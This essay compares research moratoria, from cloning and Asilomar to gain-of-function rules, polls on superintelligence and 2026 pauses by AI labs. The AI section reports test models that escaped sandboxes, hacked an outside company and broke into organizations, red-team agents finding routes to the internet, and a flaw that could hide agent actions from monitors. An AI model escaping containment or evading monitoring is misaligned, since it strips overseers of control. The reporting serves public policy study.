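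First Things' *Shall We Clone?* described the commission's attention to religion as an exception to the usual American practice of keeping it out of policy debates. But the commission used arguments from scripture or revelation mainly as information about what citizens believed, and did not base its recommendation on them. The law professor Michael Perry, whom Kaveny cites, considers such restraint deeply unfair to believers, because they have to translate their convictions into secular terms before anyone will count them, while secular citizens can usually speak as they always do. One can reply that the same restraint protects believers from each other, since a Baptist would not want Catholic doctrine made into law.

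Religious conviction could still influence policy indirectly. The commission treated sustained moral opposition as a practical obstacle, so a belief it would not accept as a reason could count if enough people held it strongly enough. That is realistic, but it rewards groups for being numerous and stubborn, when public reason was supposed to give more weight to the quality of their arguments.

### Did the experts narrow the question?

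The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a group critical of the biotechnology industry that is now called ETC Group, was one of the first to attack the 1997 report. Its director, Pat Mooney, said that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate "solely to a question of safety". RAFI called the result a "placebo ban" that would calm the public while private laboratories could go on cloning human embryos. It argued that nobody would be ready to clone a child for about five years, so the law would expire just as it began to matter. RAFI also complained that the commission had ignored the Roslin Institute's patent claims, which covered the cloning of all mammals, including humans.

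RAFI was careless in places. It gave the number of attempts that produced Dolly as 177 instead of 277, and wrongly expected commercial cloning of people within five years. It also unfairly accused the commission of avoiding the moral questions, which the commission's report discussed in long chapters. But RAFI was right that a halt sacrifices very little if it forbids only what nobody can do yet. Such a halt can also relieve politicians of the pressure to make a lasting decision.

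The sociologist John Evans thought the whole American debate about human genetic engineering had become narrower. Ritola's *Playing God?*, a review of Evans's 2002 book of the same name, explains how Evans distinguishes "thick" from "thin" debate. In a thick debate, people ask what ends a technology serves and whether those ends are good, while in a thin one they take the ends for granted and discuss only how to use the technology.

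According to Wolpe's (2003) *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, Evans studied which authors cited one another between 1959 and 1974. Geneticists had once talked openly about improving the human species, which brought them into conflict with theologians, who considered the purpose of human life their subject. When legislators began to consider restrictions, the scientists retreated to the more modest aim of relieving suffering. They also steered the debate toward government advisory commissions, where bioethicists gradually replaced the theologians. In a summary of his research for the Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, Evans added that the change had pushed aside some secular kinds of argument, including arguments from duty.

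Wolpe, a bioethicist, admired the book but noticed that Evans did not count people as bioethicists if they argued about ultimate ends. That excluded Ramsey, Fletcher and even Leon Kass, who was then chairing the President's Council on Bioethics. Given this definition, Evans's finding that bioethicists argue thinly is unsurprising. The Council is also a counterexample to his account of commissions, because it published a long argument about the meaning of having children in the year his book appeared.

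### Asilomar and genome editing

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, has made a similar criticism with her colleagues Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha. Their main example is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and had halted some of the experiments in 1974. They met to agree on how to resume them. Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government.

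Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha's *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) describes how the organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left ethics and the possible use of engineered organisms as weapons off the agenda. The participants asked what would happen if an engineered bacterium escaped and infected people, and they devised four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment to prevent it. They did not consider releasing engineered organisms on purpose, because they did not think they could assess the risks reliably. Most of the participants were Americans, and nobody came from a developing country. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing so in private.

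Farmers later planted genetically modified crops, deliberately releasing engineered organisms, and people argued bitterly about patents, farmers' livelihoods, the environment and food. An article in Issues in Science and Technology describes this as the public reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed. That may be right, but it is hard to know whether an earlier discussion would have prevented the quarrel. Many of its causes, such as distrust of large seed companies, had little to do with what molecular biologists discussed in 1975.

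Hurlbut (2015) recounts in *Limits of Responsibility* that the biologists and ethicists who called for a moratorium on genome editing in April 2015 described themselves as "interested stakeholders". In a newspaper article that month, *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) replied that such calls were no substitute for a richer public debate. They objected to letting the people who called for the halt also decide what everyone would discuss during it, but they did not oppose restraint itself.

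The main defense of narrowing the question is that it lets people agree. The biologists at Asilomar knew how to contain a bacterium, so they could settle that question in a few days. If they had also had to decide who should own seeds, they might never have finished. The 1997 commission had ninety days, and its members would not have agreed on what children are for even with much more time. Wolpe defends narrow commissions on principle. He thinks a liberal democracy should discuss ultimate ends in newspapers, from pulpits and around watercoolers, but not in presidential commissions.

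This division of labor is sensible if someone eventually brings the two discussions together. A legislature could consider both the commission's report on safety and the views of clergy. But legislators who are short of time may treat the report as complete and drop the moral objections before anyone has answered them. The danger is greatest if a halt ends automatically once the technique is safe, because some supporters of the halt will have expected a moral debate that never took place.

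Germany has shown that a divided country can openly debate a moral ban and still reach a decision. In 2011 its national Ethics Council considered the testing of embryos before a doctor places them in the womb. Eleven members wanted to forbid it in all circumstances, and they wrote that an enlightened society may refuse a technology that violates fundamental norms. Thirteen members would have allowed it under strict conditions, and parliament followed them. The two sides never agreed, but both had stated their real reasons, and the law was much stricter than it might have been if the council had discussed only medical risks.

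### What Americans said about superintelligence in 2025

Before the public's values can decide anything, someone has to find out what they are. The Future of Life Institute released a poll on advanced AI in October 2025, three days before its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes public support one of the conditions for lifting a prohibition. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the poll from 29 September to 5 October, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

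Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports, as its headline result, that 64% want nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is "proven safe and controllable." According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this figure combines the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Transformer disclosed that its publisher receives money from the institute.

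Fortune (2025) reported that 64% did not want superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, but did not mention that this figure included the 30% who never wanted it. The difference between the two answers matters a great deal for how long a halt should last. If scientists showed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% who wanted to wait for proof should be satisfied. Together with the 16% who already accepted its development, they would make up half the country. The 30% would presumably still object, though some of them may have said "never" only because they think superintelligence can never be safe.

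The institute also reported that only 5% supported the status quo, which it described as fast, unregulated development. These respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette groups them with people who would leave development to normal business processes, for a total of 16%. If normal business processes count as the status quo, then 16% support it. Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who chose normal business processes and everyone who was unsure.

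The poll still has some value. Four times as many people rejected development under current conditions as accepted it, and no reasonable way of sorting the answers would reverse that. But the institute was campaigning for a prohibition, so it is worth comparing its results with those of other pollsters. The institute itself cites the table's 2025 figures from YouGov and Quinnipiac. The older figures come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* and from PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

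| Date | Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIMS | AI development is too fast | 49% |
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute | They would prefer to slow AI development down | 72% |
| September 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI | 63% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | They are concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
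| April 2025 | Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good | 44% |
| April 2025 | Quinnipiac | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Development should wait until it is safe and controllable | 34% |

All these polls found more worry than enthusiasm, but the figures depend heavily on the question. In 2023, 49% of people told one pollster that AI was developing too fast, while 72% told another that they would rather slow it down. That year, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI, but two years later only 30% said "never". Opinion may have softened, but more likely, many people who want the technology stopped will choose a conditional answer when one is offered.

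### Wording, knowledge and intensity

The people in the 2025 survey read a description of superhuman AI before they rated its benefits and risks. The description was balanced, mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It also said that many AI researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI, possibly within weeks. Most respondents had probably never considered this. Their answers therefore show what Americans think just after reading a short text about superintelligence, which may differ from what they usually think.

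Some respondents may have misread the questions. When Bryson Gillette asked whether the potential extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called it a bad reason. A few may believe this, but others probably missed the "not" or meant that extinction would be bad.

Respondents could also support more than one policy. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. They may want a pause now and strict rules later, or they may support any policy that sounds cautious. A legislature choosing between a pause and regulation would need to know which they prefer.

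The poll shows how hard it is to identify people who understand the subject, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give their views more weight. Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about AI's existing abilities. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than others to favor development. The test was also not neutral, because it counted people as knowledgeable if they said that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. That may be accurate, but people who believe it have more reason to be afraid, so high scorers would be expected to worry more.

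A poll also counts a strong conviction and a passing opinion equally. Only about half of the respondents said they had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. Similarly, a majority that mildly disapproves of cloning might outvote a few couples for whom it is the only way to have a genetically related child. The 1997 commission's rule protects such couples by requiring the benefits of a ban to clearly outweigh its harms. A pollster could learn something about how strongly people feel by asking what they would give up for a ban, such as an earlier cure for a disease in their own family.

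The most useful question for deciding when a halt should end would be whether people would still object to superintelligence if scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

### Asking fewer people for longer

A citizens' assembly, or the smaller citizens' jury, is meant to remedy some of these problems. Organizers choose ordinary people more or less at random, have them listen to experts and advocates over several days or weekends, and ask them to discuss what they heard and make recommendations. Members have time to find out what a question means and must explain their answers to people who disagree.

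The disadvantage of an assembly is its much smaller sample. A random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 10 for an assembly of 100. If such an assembly voted 60 to 40 to allow a technology, the whole country could just possibly be evenly split after the same discussions. The people who accept an invitation to spend several weekends on public policy also may not be typical.

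Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha raise a deeper objection in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Most exercises of this kind happen only once, with an agenda that experts set beforehand, and they rarely reach poor or excluded people. Members cannot replace the question they are given with a better one. The three prefer a method that the National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which citizens and analysts return repeatedly to their original questions as they learn more. That would suit a long moratorium, since people could reconsider the question every few years. But it would be expensive, and it would be unclear when the discussion was over.

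An assembly can also reach a conclusion that most of the country rejects. Its vote would be good evidence of what citizens would think if they studied the subject, but the other citizens have not studied it or agreed to the assembly's conclusion. Ireland dealt with this problem by holding a referendum on its constitutional restrictions on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens helped to frame the choice by recommending a more liberal law in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change the following year. Many Irish people still thought the result was morally wrong, but they could not say that officials or experts had decided for them.

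### Whose agreement counts

A referendum decides the question only for the country that holds it. That is enough for cloning, since a cloned child in one country poses little danger to people in another. But inherited changes to DNA can spread across borders, and Jasanoff and her colleagues argue in Issues in Science and Technology that decisions about them must be accountable to humanity as a whole.

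It is hard to see who could speak for humanity. When the American and British academies helped set up an international commission on heritable editing, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) called the commission premature and problematic in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*. They did not think one body of experts should set the agenda for countries with very different regulatory traditions, and they wanted representatives from varied social, political and religious backgrounds to take part. Saha and colleagues proposed a global observatory that would bring such people together to broaden and improve discussion, not to advise governments on policy. It could report that Indonesians and Norwegians see the question differently, for example, but someone else would have to decide what policy to adopt.

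If each country decides for itself about a technology whose dangers cross borders, the most permissive country in effect decides for all. If every country must agree before a halt can end, one government can prolong it indefinitely, perhaps to win concessions on something else. Counting people instead of governments would give India and China together about a third of the world's votes, and most people in small countries would not feel that they had consented to the result.

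The case for asking foreigners is even stronger for superintelligence, but the 2025 poll asked only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. When Bryson Gillette asked them who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organizations were among their top choices. Many seem to think the United States should not make the decision alone, but they would give it to the kind of expert body that Jasanoff and her colleagues distrust.

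## How pauses on each ground have held and ended

People who favor pausing a technology for safety expect the pause to end once the danger has passed, while critics such as Matthew Barnett expect it to last far longer than planned. Scientists, governments and companies have halted several kinds of research since 1974, and the results give some support to both predictions.

### Engineered DNA and dangerous viruses

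In mid-1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had evaluated the dangers. Biologists feared that joining DNA from different organisms might accidentally create something that caused cancer. No law required anyone to comply. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* describes how the halt ended at the Asilomar conference in February 1975, about seven months after it began. Experts there estimated the risk of each kind of experiment and agreed to continue under strict limits. Official American guidelines followed in July 1976.

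The scientists resumed the experiments because they had agreed on precautions, though nobody had shown that the experiments were harmless. They may also have been swayed by a warning from one of them that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation. Berg noticed that people at the meeting readily saw the risks of other scientists' experiments but not of their own, which is a reason to distrust some of their estimates. But in 2008 he wrote that no major incidents had been reported.

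In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier work, halted such experiments within the city. A panel of residents who did no such research heard both sides and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977. This halt, which depended on public agreement, also lasted about seven months, though the panel considered a narrow question and spoke for only one city.

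In January 2012, after two groups had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. It lasted a year because governments needed longer to decide on rules. The American government later halted funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus a new ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals.

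In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists to voluntarily pause existing experiments, regardless of who funded them. A federal advisory board spent much of the next two years weighing the risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health lifted the funding halt in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing each proposal.

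Again, the halt ended because officials had a way to judge the danger, though they had not found that it was gone. Someone who thought the experiments too risky in 2014 could reasonably still have thought so in 2018. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government replaced its policy.

### Why Congress never banned cloning

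Nearly everyone in Congress opposed reproductive cloning, but Congress never banned it. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015) describes the attempts to pass a ban. Representative Vernon Ehlers introduced the first bill within days of the news about Dolly, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000. In 1998 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban that would expire after ten years, with a fine of $1 million. Neither bill reached a vote.

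Attempts in the US Congress to ban human cloning stalled over whether to allow cloned embryos to be made for research. Republicans mostly supported bills that would have banned making any cloned human embryo, while Democrats mostly supported bills that banned only placing one in a womb. Opponents of the narrower bills called them "clone-and-kill" laws, because scientists could make a cloned embryo but could then only freeze it indefinitely or destroy it. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a narrower bill by 213 votes to 204.

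A legislator who believed that research cloning killed human beings could think the narrow ban was worse than no law, because it would seem to approve the killing. Legislators who hoped the research would cure diseases could likewise prefer no law to the broad ban. Each side probably also saw the popular ban on cloning children as its best chance of winning the argument about research, so neither wanted to pass it separately. In 2001 Representative Brian Kerns proposed a compromise that would have banned cloning with the intent to start a pregnancy and left open what scientists did with cloned embryos, but it also failed.

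The President's Council on Bioethics wanted to break this deadlock when it proposed a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a four-year moratorium on research cloning. It warned that if Congress debated reproductive cloning at length and still did not ban it, this would amount to "public willingness" to keep it legal. That seems wrong, because legislators left it legal as a side effect of refusing to give way on research cloning.

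Some states still restricted cloning. By 2015 seven banned all human cloning and ten more banned only reproductive cloning. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration had written to the review boards of research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The New Atlantis reports that the agency took no further action. The agency's authority was doubtful, but its safety-based refusal was the closest the country came to a national halt that covered private clinics.

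Nobody has yet given good evidence of having cloned a child. The law is probably only a small part of the reason, since cloning is difficult and few people want it.

### Australia's required review

Australia banned both kinds of cloning in December 2002. Its parliament cited ethical concerns in the law and made violations punishable by prison. It also required an independent review after two years. The reviewers had to consider developments in science and medicine as well as "community standards", so the review covered both safety evidence and social values.

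A retired judge, John Lockhart, led the review, which reported in December 2005. His committee recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning but allowing scientists to clone embryos for research under license. It reasoned that the greater the possible benefit of an activity, the more serious and widely shared the moral objections must be to justify forbidding it. It thought that reproductive cloning should stay illegal under this test, but that the objections to research cloning were not shared widely enough to justify a ban.

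Prime Minister John Howard's government was reluctant to change the law, but it let members of parliament vote according to conscience. The change passed the Senate by 34 votes to 32 in November 2006 and the House of Representatives by 82 to 62 in December.

New evidence does not explain the change well. The most impressive results in research cloning had come from Hwang Woo Suk in South Korea, and his claims were collapsing just as the Lockhart committee reported. By the end of 2006 the scientific case for cloning embryos was in some ways weaker than it had appeared a year earlier. The review mattered because it made parliament revisit a moral question on which opinion was closely divided. American opponents of research cloning would have had reason to fear the same from the four-year moratorium that the President's Council proposed.

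### Two international agreements about dignity

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. In the preamble, the governments justified the ban mainly by saying that deliberately creating such people treats them as instruments and is contrary to human dignity. They set no end date and allowed no exceptions.

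The protocol came into force in 2001 and still binds the roughly half of the organization's members that ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed. The governments reached agreement partly by letting each country define "human being" for itself. A country that does not define an embryo as a human being can therefore ratify the protocol and still allow research cloning. Congress never found a similar way to avoid deciding whether an embryo is a human being.

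In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to cover research cloning as well. In 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and governments eventually gave up on a treaty, much the same result as in Congress.

In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to outlaw all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Supporters could read this as condemning all cloning, and others as condemning only the kinds that offend dignity. The New Atlantis writes that 84 countries "ratified" the declaration, but they only voted for it, and it is not binding. Britain, India and South Korea voted against it, and Britain continued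 to license research cloning.

### From a call to pause AI to a request for the means

No general pause followed the 2023 open letter on AI. The signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to one, but no government did. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded an AI company the same year.

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted something more modest. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in late July, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work.

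The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The timing helped their case. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be necessary to slow AI development to give society time to protect itself.

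The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees wanted to prepare a way to slow down later, not to slow down immediately. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already needed could therefore sign the same statement. The drawback was that signatories did not have to say what would start or end a slowdown. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had since moved to another company, wanted developers to begin designing slowdown arrangements before the government became involved.

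### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported that the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, on models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September.

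In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next halt was broader. In September the company suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access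 and improved its ability to monitor models and shut them down. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

This was a reasonable test, since the agents could have found a problem OpenAI could not fix. The company also said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would have let them hide their activity from its monitors. But OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and decided when to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

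A day before that announcement, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the groups had not verified this.

On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next halt, which did not follow an accident. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it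 had at the time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei also promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

The halt was partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay. He also said that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

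Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continued, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace within a year. The delay might therefore greatly affect Anthropic's position among its competitors but do little to slow AI as a whole.

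*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. This moratorium has a fixed length. It gives people time to look for problems, but they don't have to show that there are none before it ends.

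By early December 2026, OpenAI was training its most capable models again and Anthropic was still waiting to begin pretraining. Both had acted voluntarily.

Both companies had halted work for safety, but OpenAI was beginning to appeal to social values as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity’s control over its own future". Such a limit would not automatically end when engineers had made the system safe, because people could lose their agency even to a system that followed instructions.

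### Pauses without lifting conditions

In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on the possibility that AI systems would build their own successors. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, asked what a pause was supposed to achieve. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause requires specifying what starts it, what ends it and who decides. But it had not said how well researchers would need to understand their models before work resumed, or who would check. Hahn wrote that a pause without such conditions "is merely a deferral".

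Hahn was a little unfair to Anthropic, which he described as calling for a worldwide pause. Metz and Ghaffary quote the company as saying only that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". It can be sensible to create that option before deciding exactly when to use it. A deferral can also be useful if people know what they will do with the time, as OpenAI did when it searched for flaws in September. But Hahn's questions have to be answered before anyone uses the option, and competitors who are losing money during a halt will find it harder to agree on the answers.

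Anthropic's own delay had a condition for ending, but a private one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides whether its security is good enough. The blogger accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay happened, but it doesn't show whether the delay achieved its purpose.

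Amodei did not want the industry to rely on such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he wants legislation that includes mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development. ABC News reports that he would block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. This would be a pause for any developer that could not make those improvements.

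His critics at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wanted much more. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would then end because of China's actions, even if AI had become no safer.

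### When a moratorium would serve a country's own interest

The fear that a rival will continue is the most common reason for thinking a general pause on AI is impossible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses game theory to argue that a country might choose to pause out of self-interest. The paper, a preprint from May 2026 that had not been peer reviewed, imagines two countries that could develop superintelligence. Each chooses to race or to pause and make its work as safe as possible. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both countries.

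The result depends on four main variables:

- the capability gap, which is how far one country is ahead;
- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control (C), measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1;
- technological uncertainty (σ), which is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

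Let p be a country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and s the chance that a racing country keeps control if it wins, here 0.85. If the rival pauses, the country does best to pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × (1 − p) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

B measures how much the speed gained by racing helps the country. When uncertainty is low, a little extra speed is likely to decide the race, so B is large and the country will race unless a catastrophe would be very harmful. A similar formula gives the higher level of harm at which the country would pause even if its rival raced.

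For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which each would pause even if the other raced |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

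On the first row's assumptions, both countries race if the cost is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. A treaty with good inspections would be most useful in this middle range, because it could give them that trust.

A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose the cost is 2 and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause whatever its rival does. But the rival races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Two equal countries could keep a mutual pause at the same cost.

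The paper rightly argues that a country does not need to be generous to accept a moratorium. If its leaders believe that losing control would be many times worse than losing to a rival, they should want to stop. However, the paper's model may make a pause look better than it is. In the model, when both countries pause, one of them still eventually wins, with no risk of catastrophe and no loss from waiting. The model therefore assumes that the moratorium will end in safe superintelligence, although nobody knows whether it would. It leaves out the possibility that the moratorium lasts for decades, which Barnett feared and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was willing to accept.

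Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe the danger is serious. They cite expert warnings, polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but do not mention that President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They acknowledge that politicians may care more about the next election than about their country's long-term interest, and that adding more countries would probably make a moratorium less stable. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, though their affiliation does not affect the mathematics.

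In this model, two countries pause only for safety. Losing control of a superintelligence would hurt both, so each has its own reason to prevent it. If only one country objected to even a safe superintelligence, the other would keep working, because no shared danger would give it a reason to stop. An international halt based on social values would therefore require both countries to share those values, or one to offer the other something in return for stopping.

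### Do halts for safety end sooner?

The table sets out the record. A company halt depends only on the company's own decision, so it has no legal force.

| Halt | Stated ground | Legal force | Lifting condition | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Safety | Voluntary | Evaluation of the dangers | Ended in 1975 with agreed precautions |
| Reproductive cloning, Council of Europe, 1998 | Dignity | Binds countries that ratify | None | In force since 2001 |
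| Reproductive cloning, US drug agency, 1998 | Safety | Disputed | Answers to the safety questions | No permission granted; Congress passed no ban |
| All human cloning, Australia, 2002 | Mainly ethical concerns | Criminal law | None, but a required review | Research cloning legal under license since the 2006 change; reproductive cloning still banned |
| All human cloning, United Nations, 2005 | Dignity and protection of life | None | None | Never withdrawn; some countries license research cloning |
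| Gain-of-function research, US, 2014 | Safety | Refusal of funds | A new policy for judging risks | Ended in 2017; new halt ordered in 2025 |
| Open letter on AI, 2023 | Both | None | At least six months, with shared safety protocols | Never began |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Safety | None | Better security, as judged by OpenAI | Ended after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Safety | None | Better security and alignment, as judged by Anthropic | Due to last until at least January 2027 |

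The safety halts that ended lasted between 11 days and a little over three years, while the European protocol has been in force since 2001. The protocol is a ban that was never meant to end, so the difference may show only that bans last longer than moratoria, not that halts for safety end sooner. A fair test would need a ban based purely on safety or a moratorium based purely on values, and the table has no clear example of either.

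The American drug agency's refusal counts against the simple pattern. It is based on safety and has outlasted every other safety halt in the table, because cloning is still dangerous. Unlike the halts on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, it could not be ended by laboratory precautions. Keeping an engineered bacterium in a secure laboratory reduces the danger, but no such precaution would protect a cloned child from being born with a malformed heart. A safety halt seems to end quickly when people can agree on precautions, even if they know little more about the danger.

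Australia's law is the opposite kind of exception to the pattern. Its moral ban on research cloning ended after four years because the law required a review and a narrow majority had come to disagree with the ban. The ban on reproductive cloning survived the same review, but it had both safety and moral arguments behind it, so its survival does not show which arguments sustained it. Nobody will know whether the moral objection is enough by itself until cloning children becomes safe.

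Who decides when a pause ends may matter as much as the ground for it. OpenAI ended its September halt in 11 days, and the biologists at Asilomar ended theirs in seven months, but the government took more than three years to end its pause on gain-of-function research. People who want to do the work have a reason to end a pause quickly, while officials get little credit for a successful experiment and much blame for an epidemic. This pattern doesn't always hold, since the flu researchers of 2012 kept their own halt for six times as long as they had promised.

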